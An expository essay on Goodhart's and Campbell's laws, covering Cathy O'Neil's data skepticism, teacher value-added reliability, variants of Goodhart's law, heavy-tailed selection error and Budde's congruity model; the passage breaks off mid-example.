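# Measuring how optimisation against a proxy distorts the quantity it stands for

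## Cathy O'Neil's data skepticism and the meaning of distortion

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a target quantity that is hard or impossible to measure. Schools use test scores in place of learning, and lenders use credit scores in place of the chance that a borrower will repay. A proxy can work well for years while nobody has a reason to raise it. Once a salary, a loan or a ranking depends on it, people start trying to raise it. The proxy may then rise more than the target quantity does, or rise while the target quantity falls.

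In August 2013 Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had moved from finance into data science, warned business readers that measuring something would distort it. In her essay *On Being a Data Skeptic*, published by O'Reilly, she advised them not to rely on "one distortable metric" and wrote, "if you can, measure the distortion." The advice takes up a few lines of a long essay, most of which explains how people come to need it.

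O'Neil criticised data practitioners who were so taken with their tools that they mistook a "noisy approximation" for the perfect answer. She also disagreed with people who dismissed the whole field as hype, pointing out that the methods work in some areas. Spam filters, for example, had become so good that hardly anyone noticed them any more. A skeptic, in her sense, questions claims that others take for granted and sets up reasonable experiments to test them. On that definition, a skeptic would test for distortion rather than assume it, as a cynic would.

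### Four concerns and their examples

The essay's list of what goes wrong comes from Susan Webber, whose 2006 article on the addiction to metrics, "Management's Great Addiction", addressed finance professionals before the credit crisis. O'Neil updated the list for big data. In a passage she later reprinted on her website, above Edmans's *The Dangers of Sustainability Metrics*, Webber called numbers abstractions and complained that managers' faith in them often outweighs "seemingly irrefutable facts". O'Neil attributes this faith partly to mathematics' reputation for objectivity, which makes a formula's conclusion look inevitable whether or not it is right. She argues that people who enjoy that feeling of control then handle uncertainty badly, and describes colleagues who insist on a measure of a model's fit to three decimal places when the error bars are so wide that nobody can tell the sign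 of the result.

Alex Edmans, a finance professor at London Business School, uses an economic model to argue that this reliance on numbers does damage even when nobody cheats. A company can credibly report how many jobs it created but not how good they are. If it must publish the count, the share price will reflect the count more fully than the quality. Managers whose pay follows the share price will then tend to add jobs, even where improving the existing ones would create more long-term value.

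Webber next discusses weak proxies, and O'Neil's costliest example is the mortgage rating. Before the financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave AAA, their top grade, to securities backed by home loans. Many of these loans were a new and reckless kind, known in the trade as "NINJA" mortgages, made to people without jobs. The loans were too new to have a default history, so the modellers used that of older, higher-quality mortgages, and the models, in O'Neil's words, "failed miserably". She does not consider this an innocent error, because the people involved were collecting bonuses and staying in business, and the models worked for those purposes.

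Old loan records also mislead when lenders begin to sell on more of their loans, an effect for which Gamba and Hennesy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, cite Rajan, Seru and Vig (2010). A lender that will not hold a loan has less reason to look into the borrower beyond the facts that fit on a form. Past default rates, recorded when lenders checked borrowers more closely, are then lower than future ones.

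Counting clicks on adverts illustrates a badly framed problem. An advertiser wants to know how many sales an advert caused that would not have happened otherwise, but nobody can observe that directly. So advertisers count people who clicked and then bought or, because there are few of them, people who clicked, or even people who merely saw the advert. Each step provides more data but measures something further from what the advertiser wants to know. If 100 people buy a perfume after seeing its advert on a luxury shopping site, and 90 of them would have bought it anyway, the advertiser counts 100 sales when the advert caused only 10. This happens because people who visit such sites are already more likely to buy perfume. O'Neil also reports that the advertising firm media6degrees had found large numbers of clicks by robots, which never buy anything. Advertisers who learned of these problems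 mostly kept counting clicks, because they had few alternatives and many bonuses depended on the inflated figures.

O'Neil says modellers consistently ignore incentives, especially when they gain from the result. Gaming means raising the proxy by acts that do not improve the target quantity. Her example of a measure that resists gaming fairly well is the FICO score, the credit score that American mortgage lenders consult. People can raise their score by paying their bills on time, which is very nearly what the lender wants to know about. She remarks that most people would not call this gaming at all. The ratings of mortgage securities were much easier to game. The agencies kept their models from the public but described them to the banks that assembled the securities and had a motive to exploit the models.

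O'Neil concludes from these cases that whether people can game a model, and how far, depends on which proxies it uses and how strong they are. She argues that people will game a model with high stakes, wide use and a visible formula, so good results on old data prove little. Her test is whether such a model works when the people it judges know how it works.

The FICO score is less sound than it first appears. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, O'Neil and her co-authors point out that mortgage payments have long counted towards the score, while rent payments began to count only in 2014, and then only in some versions. This gap in coverage would exist even if no borrower had ever tried to raise a score. But borrowers do try, and Gamba and Hennesy quote Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, who worries that scores may no longer mean what they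 used to because people are "so focused on their scores".

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

O'Neil writes that the feedback loop of measuring and gaming is called Campbell's law or Goodhart's law, depending on one's background. The two laws are closely related but concern different subjects.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the remark now known as Goodhart's law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had been setting policy using statistical relationships involving the money supply, and those relationships had broken down. The shocks of 1973 and 1974 explained some of the breakdown, but it looked worst in the quantities that the banks had chosen as targets. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once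 someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart meant it as a joke. The best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is broader because it covers any measure and any target.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, presented his version in Hungary in May 1974 and published it in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He called it a pair of "pessimistic laws". He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

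Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but some of it is well chosen. People in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, which they distrusted, even though there were elaborate precautions around counting votes and few around the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs and money, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything.

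Another of Campbell's cases shows the difference between the two laws in the pair. Some police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solve. Officers could improve it by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which makes the rate inaccurate. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, Campbell's source believed, some that the burglar had not committed. This second practice makes justice worse as well as making the rate inaccurate.

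Goodhart's remark covers only the failure of the statistic. O'Neil is closer to Campbell when she warns managers that they will distort the thing they want to measure.

Gamba and Hennesy work out the effect of Goodhart's law in a credit model, and their result bears on O'Neil's claim about strong and weak proxies. Let $x$ be a true fact about a borrower, such as the logarithm of the ratio of assets to debt. The borrower repays with probability $F(a + bx)$, where $F$ is a standard function that turns a score into a probability. The lender estimates the intercept $a$ and slope $b$ from past borrowers, who had no reason to falsify $x$ because nobody was using it to set their interest rate. New borrowers know the formula and can, at some cost, report $x + m$ instead of $x$, though the extra $m$ does not improve their ability to repay. If the lender keeps using the old $a$ and $b$, it will overestimate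 repayment. If it re-estimates them from the new borrowers, the intercept, the slope or both will be lower.

The only perfectly stable proxy is one with $b = 0$, where $x$ never predicted repayment. This seems to conflict with O'Neil's remark to the Los Angeles Times (2016) that "you can really only game a model if it's weak." In the credit model, borrowers manipulate a proxy because it is informative, since otherwise the lender would give it no weight. I think the two claims can be reconciled only by separating two senses of "strong". A proxy may be strong because it predicts well while nobody interferes with it, or because it is hard to raise without also raising the target quantity. Her FICO example concerns the second sense, which a lender cannot judge from how well the proxy predicted repayment in historical data.

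In the model, inflated reports worsen the lender's predictions only when borrowers inflate by different amounts. Suppose every borrower adds the same amount $\delta$ to the report. The true value is then the reported value minus $\delta$, so the probability of repayment is $F((a - b\delta) + b\tilde{x})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is what the borrower reports. The lender lowers the intercept by $b\delta$ and predicts exactly as well as if everyone had been honest. In one version of the model, lenders even do best by giving the proxy extra weight, so that all borrowers inflate it and a single correction works for everyone. But Gamba and Hennessy find that borrowers with a low true $x$ have the most to gain from manipulating, so the lender loses information as weak borrowers move up among stronger ones. Uniform inflation still misleads anyone who uses the average to judge whether things are improving.

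### Noise, wrong proxies and spoilt proxies

People who complain that a metric is bad may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

Noise is random error in a proxy, and it is present whether or not anyone tries to raise the proxy. O'Neil's standard example is scoring teachers by their pupils' test results, where two scores for the same teacher in the same year can differ widely. Noise raises some scores and lowers others, and it shrinks with more observations.

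A proxy can also be wrong from the start. The default history of safe mortgages was a poor guide to reckless ones even before any banker tried to exploit it, and a count of clicks includes people who would have bought anyway, even if every clicker is honest. More data make such measures more precise but do not correct the error. An analyst can discover the fault before anyone attaches a reward to the proxy if there is some record of the target quantity to compare it with.

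Then there is the proxy that was serviceable until pressure spoilt it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as a metric that people can use to improve a system, and that they go on using until further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". Optimisation pressure is a name for how hard people, or computer programs, work to raise the proxy, or how strictly someone selects candidates by it. Distortion, in the sense that a person could hope to measure, is the part of a rise in the proxy, under such pressure, that the target quantity does not match. If $\Delta P$ is the rise in the proxy and $\Delta T$ the rise in the target quantity over the same period, then

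$$\text{distortion} = \Delta P - \Delta T,$$

with both in the same units. A score that goes up by 10 points while the target quantity improves by the equivalent of 4 has a distortion of 6. The subtraction is trivial. The trouble is in $\Delta T$, which people used a proxy to avoid measuring, and in the phrase "the equivalent of", which presumes some agreed rate of exchange between the two scales.

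Historical data can reveal noise and often a wrong proxy, but data from before the pressure began cannot contain distortion, so O'Neil would not accept a test on old data as proof that a model works. Confusing these faults also leads to the wrong fix. An agency that mistakes distortion for noise will collect more of the same figures and average them, which produces a steadier estimate of an inflated number. If it mistakes distortion for a wrong proxy, it may switch to a new one, which people will also learn to raise.

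Real cases mix the faults. The mortgage ratings used the wrong history and then came under pressure from banks that understood the formula. Anyone measuring the distortion in them would first have to subtract the error that was already there.

### *Weapons of Math Destruction* and a critic

In her 2016 book, *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil shifted her focus from practitioners' mistakes to the people their models affect. InfoQ's *Book Review* lists the marks of a "weapon of math destruction" as opacity, scale and damage: people cannot see how the model works, it governs a great many of them, and it hurts them. The book also returns to the older worry about proxies. A columnist at Inside Higher Ed saw in it a recurring distinction between proxy data and directly valid data, such as baseball statistics, which record the game itself.

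Scale matters for distortion because it raises the reward for gaming and leaves nobody outside the system. One example, which O'Neil had already raised in the 2013 essay, is the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American colleges. So many applicants consult it that colleges compete for top students with their rank in mind, and widespread gaming has followed. O'Neil reports that some people argue the pursuit of rank has lowered the quality of education across the country. Even without dishonesty, a college may climb the list by drawing strong applicants away from a rival, though the country's students as a whole learn no more than before. There is no agreed measure of college quality, so the claim that it fell remains open to dispute, and O'Neil is careful to present it as an argument.

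O'Neil attacked opacity, but in the essay she had also warned that transparent models invite gaming, and officials give much the same reason for keeping formulas secret. In 2016 she answered that people have a right to know how they are judged, and that if knowing a formula is enough to defeat it, the formula should be better. She did not want teachers to "sneakily get better scores". Her argument is persuasive as a matter of justice, but it assumes that someone can build the better formula, and for many target quantities nobody has.

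The economist Jason Collins reviewed the book sympathetically but thought it combined separate complaints. *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction* (Collins, 2017) sorts its cases into botched mathematics, mathematics that works well for its owner but harms someone else, and mathematics that has unforeseen effects once it is in use. He thinks O'Neil is at her best on botched mathematics, such as the teacher scores, but he puts most of her targets in the other two categories. Her critique, he writes, is usually "not so much about the maths" as about unfair use. In one of her cases, Florida drivers with clean records and poor credit paid on average $1,552 more for car insurance than drivers with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction. Credit scores predict how customers respond to price as well as how they drive, and the insurer was setting prices on both, so its model may have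 been working as the insurer wanted, even though it looks like a broken measure of driving risk.

The formula for distortion would miss one kind of harm in Collins's third group. If longer prison sentences make people more likely to reoffend, and judges give longer sentences to people with high risk scores, then the scores help to cause the offences they predict. A borrower whom a model wrongly marks as a bad risk may turn to a payday lender, get into difficulty and become a bad risk. Because the proxy and the target quantity move together in these cases, comparing them would show the score to be accurate despite the harm.

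He also asks what critics are comparing the models with. Human judges and bank managers also make errors, which often go unrecorded, and a bank will never learn that it turned away someone who would have repaid. O'Neil does not really dispute this. In the Los Angeles Times interview she said that a racist algorithm might still be better than the status quo, and that she wanted to audit algorithms by comparing the same setting with and without them.

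So Collins has a point about the book, because a reader interested in measurement has to set aside a lot of material about power. The criticism applies less to the essay, whose examples of clicks and mortgage ratings are measurement failures by any definition.

### Audits and what they leave unmeasured

O'Neil has since proposed auditing algorithms. In 2016 she founded a firm to do this, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which by her own account had "zero clients" at the end of that year. *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023), her statement for the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, reports work for regulators, enforcement agencies and companies, and describes the method. The auditor first asks for whom a system could fail and records the answers in an Ethical Matrix, a table with a row for each group the system affects and a column for each concern those groups raise.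 The auditor then estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, and marks the worst cells red.

A second tool, Explainable Fairness, restates a concern about discrimination as a claim that someone can check. In O'Neil's hypothetical example about student loans, the claim is that average interest rates differ by less than one percentage point between racial groups after accounting for borrowers' FICO scores. Colorado's draft rules for life insurers, which ORCAA helped to prepare, took this form. Insurers would compare denials and prices across races while accounting for factors such as age, tobacco use and policy type. According to the notes in MIT Sloan Management Review's edition of the auditing article, a difference would trigger further testing if it were statistically significant (p-value below 0.05) and larger than five percentage points.

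O'Neil compares the finished arrangement to an aircraft cockpit, with a dial for each way the system could fail and a redline where someone must act. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026), she traced her preference for many dials to her work on value at risk in finance. Value at risk estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, say 5% of the time. The figure does not depend on how large the losses are in that last 5%, so firms could push their risk there and report the same number. O'Neil also wants auditors to publish their methods, and organisations to run a new algorithm in parallel with the human process before replacing it. The last proposal is closest to the 2013 advice, because it forces an organisation to decide what working well would mean.

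One weakness of the scheme is who takes part. In AlgorithmWatch's *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, O'Neil says that her clients tend to have good and thoughtful algorithms, and that companies with really destructive ones would never hire her. Another weakness is that most of the dials track harm to particular groups, which is worth knowing but is different from the gap between a proxy and its target. The student-loan sentence takes the FICO score as given, so if borrowers have inflated their scores, or if tenants' rent has never counted, the audit's result will include that error. O'Neil and her co-authors do say that somebody must argue over whether FICO is a legitimate factor, but they leave that argument to lenders and policymakers.

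In the O'Reilly essay, O'Neil named the task of measuring distortion but gave no procedure for it. Anyone who takes her advice still has to find something to compare the proxy with, even though they used a proxy because they could not measure the target quantity directly.

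## Noise and selection: why top scorers fall short of their scores

Picking the highest scorers on a proxy creates some of the gap between the proxy and its target quantity, even when nobody has tried to raise the proxy. A very high score usually reflects both merit and luck, and the people at the top of a list have, on average, had more than their share of luck. Their merit therefore tends to be lower than their scores suggest. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and in simple cases a formula gives its size.

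### The expected shortfall

Let $P$ be a person's proxy score, $T$ the target quantity and $\varepsilon$ the noise, so that

$$P = T + \varepsilon.$$

Measure each from its own average, so that zero means average. Suppose that $T$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and that both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, with variances $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The reliability of the proxy is the share of its variance that comes from the target quantity:

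$$r = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

To find the expected target value at a given score, consider the difference $T - rP$. Its covariance with $P$ is $\sigma_T^2 - r(\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)$, which is zero. Since $T$ and $P$ are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence, so $T - rP$ averages zero whatever the score. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid P = p] = rp.$$

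The expected target value rises with the score, but by less, because $r$ lies between 0 and 1. The expected shortfall is $(1-r)p$, so it is largest for the people with the highest scores. The noise averages zero over the whole population but not among the winners, because a cut-off lets through more people with good luck than with bad.

Choosing by score still works here, since a higher score always means a higher expected target value. But strict selection is a form of optimisation pressure, so measuring distortion as the proxy's gain minus the target's gain would include this shortfall. An investigator who wants to know how much people cheated has to subtract the shortfall first.

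### Two scores for the same teacher

We can't observe $T$, so we can't calculate $r$ directly from its definition, but we can estimate it from two scores for each person. If the errors in the two scores are independent and equally variable, the scores have only $T$ in common, and the correlation between them is exactly $r$.

O'Neil reported a figure of this kind for teachers in *The Value Added Teacher Model Sucks* (2012), a post on her blog, mathbabe. Two value-added scores for the same teacher, in the same subject and year, had a correlation of 24%, and she called them "basically random". A value-added score estimates how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test results. Corcoran (2010), in *Can Teachers be Evaluated by their Students' Test Scores*, explains New York City's version, in which a model predicts each pupil's result from earlier results, eligibility for free lunches and other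 facts. If the model predicts 39 and the pupil gets 42, the teacher gains three points of credit. The teacher's value-added is the average of these differences over the class, which the city converted into a percentile rank.

Gary Rubinstein, a teacher and blogger, analysed the ratings of about 18,000 New York teachers after newspapers published them in February 2012 (*Gary Rubinstein's Analysis of NYC Value-Added Data, Part 1 and 2*). He looked for pairs of ratings that should agree, and found 665 teachers who had taught the same subject to two different grades in 2010. On a scale of 0 to 100, their two ratings differed by nearly 30 points on average, compared with about 33 for two ratings picked at random. One maths teacher scored 97 with her sixth grade and 6 with her seventh.

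Take $r = 0.24$ and a teacher whose score is two standard deviations above average. The expected value of what the score reliably measures is $0.24 \times 2 = 0.48$ of those units above average, and the other 1.52 is luck. There is about one chance in eight that this teacher is really below average. (Rubinstein correlated percentiles, which do not follow a bell curve, but converting them would only move 0.24 to about 0.25.)

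Still, "basically random" goes too far. The 0.48 looks tiny partly because it is measured in standard deviations of very noisy scores. The reliable part of the scores varies much less, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.24} \approx 0.49$ on the same scale, so the teacher is probably about one standard deviation above average in real differences between teachers. That would be useful to a district deciding about hundreds of people at once, but it is a poor basis for naming one of them in a newspaper, which is what O'Neil was objecting to.

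The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which Rubinstein's design does not guarantee. Both classes were in the same year, so a disruption that hurt both would raise the correlation and make the scores look more reliable than they are. The scores would look less reliable than they are if some people teach sixth-graders better than seventh-graders, because that would lower the correlation.

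Averaging several scores reduces the noise. The average of $n$ scores has reliability $\sigma_T^2 / (\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/n)$, so the average of four scores with a reliability of 0.24 each would have a reliability of 0.56. New York's teacher ratings allow a rough check of this formula. Rubinstein found a correlation of 0.35 between the 2009 and 2010 ratings of about 13,000 teachers. From that, the model predicts that an average over two to four years will correlate at 0.43 to 0.49 with the following year's rating. Di Carlo analysed the same release and found a correlation of around 0.50.

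The city's reports showed teachers the uncertainty in their scores. Corcoran reproduces a sample report for a teacher at the 43rd percentile, with a range from the 15th to the 71st. According to the *Statement on NYC Teacher Value Added Model* (2011), the estimates also included a common statistical adjustment for chance. The usual adjustment multiplies each estimate by its reliability, as the formula above does. However, if all teachers have similar amounts of data, this shrinks every estimate by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged, so a teacher at the 97th percentile stays there.

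### Reliability and validity

Two scores that agree show that a measurement is repeatable, or reliable. Whether it is valid, meaning that it measures good teaching, is another matter, because an error that repeats will also make scores agree. The economist Jesse Rothstein separates the two possibilities. Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, writes a teacher's average result for one year, after the model's adjustments, as

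$$\bar{A}_{jt} = \mu_j + b_j + v_{jt} + e_{jt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true effect of teacher $j$, and $b_j$ is a lasting bias. A teacher known for handling restless children may be assigned them every year, and the model may not account for their restlessness. The term $v_{jt}$ is bias from pupil assignments that changes from year to year, and $e_{jt}$ is noise, such as a dog barking on test day. Comparing scores from different years reveals the variation from $v$ and $e$, but not $b$, because $b$ is in every year's score. The 0.48 in the worked example is therefore an estimate of $\mu + b$, and more scores of the same kind would not separate $\mu$ from $b$.

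Changing the test gives some idea of how much a teacher's score depends on the choice of measure. Houston's pupils took two reading tests at about the same time of year, and Corcoran and two colleagues calculated value-added from each. Of the teachers in the top fifth on the state test, more than 17% fell in the bottom two fifths on the other. A weak class cannot explain the disagreement, because the same pupils took both tests, though some of it must still be noise. *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Teacher Effect Estimates to Different Mathematics Achievement Measures* reports a similar result for two subscales of a single maths assessment. Switching between the subscales changed teachers' estimates more than switching between statistical models did.

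### The dispute over bias

Random assignment would show how large the lasting bias is. If teachers with higher value-added get pupils by lottery and their classes do better by the predicted amount, sorting cannot explain the gain. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, use this idea to define forecast bias as $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the average rise in test scores when pupils are randomly assigned a teacher whose predicted value-added is one unit higher. Forecast bias is zero when scores rise by the full predicted amount.

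Without a lottery, they used records of about 2.5 million New York pupils, whose teachers often changed grade or school. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes and replaces one teacher with another whose value-added is 0.3 higher. If the value-added scores are right, the grade's average test score should be 0.1 higher for the next year's pupils. They estimated each teacher's value-added without data from the two years being compared, so that the same luck couldn't affect both the prediction and the outcome. Actual changes closely matched predicted ones, with a forecast bias of 2.6% and a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 9.1%. When they left pupils' earlier test scores out of the model, the bias exceeded 40%, so most of the correction for sorting came from those scores.

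The method assumes that changes in teachers do not coincide with changes in the pupils. Rothstein tested this with data from North Carolina. He reproduced the main result, then checked whether the arrival of better-rated teachers also predicted pupils' scores from the year before, which those teachers could not have affected. The slope should have been zero but was 0.144. After he allowed for pupils' preparation, scores rose by only 0.89 for each one-unit rise in value-added. His preferred estimates, which also account for teachers with missing ratings, are around 0.85, a forecast bias of about 15%. Under assumptions he considers reasonable, the variance of the lasting bias is then 10% to 35% of the variance of teachers' true effects.

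Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) reply in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* that Rothstein's check is faulty. Value-added ratings are calculated from past test scores, so a lucky year can raise both a teacher's rating and the prior scores in his regression. They got his result even in simulated data with no bias. In the real New York data, the slope on prior scores fell from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052 when they excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before. They also argue that his way of filling in missing ratings creates bias.

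Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger (2014), in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, had already run the teacher-switching test on a third set of records. They detected no forecast bias, with a margin of 9 percentage points either way, and they too explained the link with prior scores as mechanical. They also summarise two earlier experiments that assigned classes at random. Neither detected bias, but their margins of 35 and 20 points were too wide to distinguish a bias of 15% from zero.

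The mechanical explanation seems to account for much of Rothstein's result, but not all of it. He found a similar link using pupils' backgrounds, such as free-lunch status and race, which luck on a test cannot affect. Chetty and colleagues reply that parents' incomes and other background facts show no such link in New York. That leaves open the possibility of some real sorting in North Carolina. Members of all three teams also took part in *Vergara v. California*, a court case about teacher effectiveness, with Chetty and Kane as expert witnesses for one side and Rothstein testifying for the other.

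For choosing teachers, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Chetty and colleagues note that all three studies attribute at least 86% of the differences in predicted value-added to teachers. Applying Rothstein's 15% to the worked example lowers the expected true effect from 0.48 to 0.41, a small drop next to the 1.52 already subtracted for noise. But noise shrinks with more years of data, whereas the model will keep misjudging a teacher if the error comes from the pupils she always gets. None of this work tests for gaming, though Chetty and colleagues mention that high stakes could degrade the scores.

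### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four variants according to what breaks the link between proxy and target, though the variants often occur together. They call the shortfall among top scorers regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable, because selecting for high scores on any inexact proxy also selects for error in the proxy.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases unlike those in which people learned how the proxy relates to the target. If a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit, a rule learned in ordinary weather for predicting damage from its readings will fail in a storm that exceeds the limit. Rating recklessly issued mortgages on the history of carefully issued ones was a similar mistake.

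Causal Goodhart comes from the actions of the person using the proxy. For example, someone may use a correct model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, then build so many that the windmills slow the wind and the model is no longer correct.

Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, which they say may be a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. Most of the gaming O'Neil describes is of this kind. It is also adversarial Goodhart when people leave the proxy alone but arrange matters so that whoever selects on it also serves their ends.

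### When stricter selection stops helping

Regressional Goodhart looks like the mild variant when errors follow a bell curve. Very large errors then almost never happen, which is why, in the formula, a higher score always means a higher expected target value. If errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge ones are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional merit.

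Suppose the merit of 10,000 candidates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A test measures merit perfectly, except that a clerical error gives ten random candidates 20 extra points.

| Number selected, from the top score down | Average merit of those selected |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.43 |
| 20 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 0 |

Selecting more strictly improves the average merit of the winners at first, but the gain then shrinks until the ten winners are no better than a random draw. Yet the correlation between score and merit across all 10,000 candidates is about 0.85, which most people would consider excellent. For a score of 20, the regression formula would predict a merit of about 14.

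In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved results of this kind for several shapes of error. In their simplest cases, the target quantity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of it. With exponential errors, whose tail is somewhat heavier than a bell curve's, the average target value among those selected rises and then stays flat as selection gets stricter. They call this weak Goodhart, because further selection is useless. With power-law errors, whose tail is heavier still, the average rises and then falls back towards 0.5, its value with no selection. The correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers also turns negative, which they call strong Goodhart. If the target has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy becomes more trustworthy at the top.

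Selection can still work when scores and the target are only weakly correlated among top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, point out that with normal errors this correlation also falls to zero while the expected target value keeps rising, a case they call benign. An employer may therefore find that test scores barely predict performance among the people it hired, even if the test helped it choose them.

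As long as errors are independent of merit, even the worst of these cases cannot leave the selector below the population average. A good candidate always needs less luck than a poor one to clear the same bar. Selection can do worse than a random draw only if large errors go with low merit. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which the expected target value among those above a threshold $m$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, towards the lowest value possible. A larger $b$ means a lighter tail of errors, so here the lighter tail does more harm, the reverse of what the independent cases would suggest. Even bell curves can produce harm if the two are linked. When target and error have covariance $c$, the slope in the regression formula becomes

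$$\frac{\sigma_T^2 + c}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + 2c},$$

which is negative if $c$ is below $-\sigma_T^2$. This can happen only when the error varies more than the target does.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever it shows. The proxy was the user's satisfaction as predicted by a model that underestimated how strongly the user would become hooked. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest predicted satisfaction had an actual satisfaction of 986, while the highest actual satisfaction of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer the simulation as an illustration and do not claim that real recommenders behave this way.

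They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that when the correlation between proxy and target is $\rho$, selecting a smaller share of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ may be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the minimum share would be 14%. The rule is too cautious to apply everywhere. In the clerical example the minimum would be 63%, but choosing only the top 1% gives much better results.

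Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from this mathematics that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The case for a limit assumes that the harmful, heavy-tailed kind of error is the norm, but Majka and El-Mhamdi say it is an open question how common heavy tails are in practice. The claim about prediction is harder to dismiss, because an investigator who checked 500 random candidates in the clerical example would probably find none of the ten errors and would declare the test perfect. Checking the ten top scorers would expose the fault, and AI researchers do something similar when they have a stronger judge re-score the outputs that a proxy ranks highest.

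## Comparing what a measure rewards with what its owner wants

Re-scoring the winners is possible only after someone has used the proxy to select them. Economists and AI researchers have also looked for ways to judge a proxy before anyone uses it, by comparing the acts that would raise it with the acts that serve the target quantity. Economists call the closeness of this match congruity. In their simplest model, congruity is the square of a cosine and equals the share of the possible benefit that the proxy can deliver.

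### The worker, the employer and the angle

The model builds on work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people paid on a measure move effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie simplified it in 1994. The version here follows *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006).

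A worker puts effort $a_i$ into task $i$. Each unit of that effort is worth $d_i$ to the employer and adds $y_i$ to a performance measure, so the value $V$ and the measure $P$ are

$$V = d \cdot a = d_1a_1 + \dots + d_na_n, \qquad P = y \cdot a + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise. The employer cannot write a contract on effort or on value, because neither can be proved, and so pays a fixed sum plus $s$ for each point of $P$. Effort costs the worker $\frac{1}{2}(a \cdot a)$, which means that each extra unit on a task is more tiring than the last.

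Leave risk aside for now. The worker maximises $s(y \cdot a) - \frac{1}{2}(a \cdot a)$ and therefore chooses $a = sy$. The vector $d$ plays no part in that choice. The surplus, meaning the value produced minus the cost of the effort, is then

$$s(d \cdot y) - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2(y \cdot y).$$

It is largest when $s = (d \cdot y)/(y \cdot y)$, where it equals $(d \cdot y)^2 / 2(y \cdot y)$. If the employer could pay for value directly, $y$ would equal $d$ and the surplus would be $\frac{1}{2}(d \cdot d)$. Dividing one by the other gives the congruity:

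$$\varphi = \frac{(d \cdot y)^2}{(d \cdot d)(y \cdot y)} = \cos^2\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the angle between $d$ and $y$. A congruity of 1 means that the measure can deliver the whole of the best attainable surplus, and 0 means that it can deliver none. The length of $y$ makes no difference, since an employer whose measure moves twice as much can pay half as much per point. A measure that points in exactly the wrong direction, such as a count of faults, also has a congruity of 1, because the employer can pay for a lower count.

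Budde's example has two tasks, say selling and studying the product range, with $d = (1,0)$ and $y = (1,1)$. Only selling is worth anything to the employer, but the measure rewards both equally. The congruity is $1^2/(1 \times 2) = 1/2$. At the best rate of pay, $s = 1/2$, the worker puts half a unit into each task. The measure rises by 1 but the value rises by only 1/2, and the surplus is 1/4 when it could have been 1/2.

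That figure assumes an employer who knows the measure is distorted and lowers the pay rate to allow for it. With $s = 1$, the right rate for a perfect measure, the worker would put a full unit into each task, at a cost of 1 for a value of 1, leaving no surplus. At any higher rate, the arrangement would lose money. Congruity therefore describes the best result a measure can achieve, and an employer who trusts the measure too much will do worse.

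### When one task makes another easier

Studying the products was pure waste in that calculation. In practice a salesperson who knows the products sells more easily. Budde allows for this with a more general cost, $a^{\mathsf T}Ka$, where $K$ is a table of numbers recording how costly each task is and how the tasks affect one another. In his example

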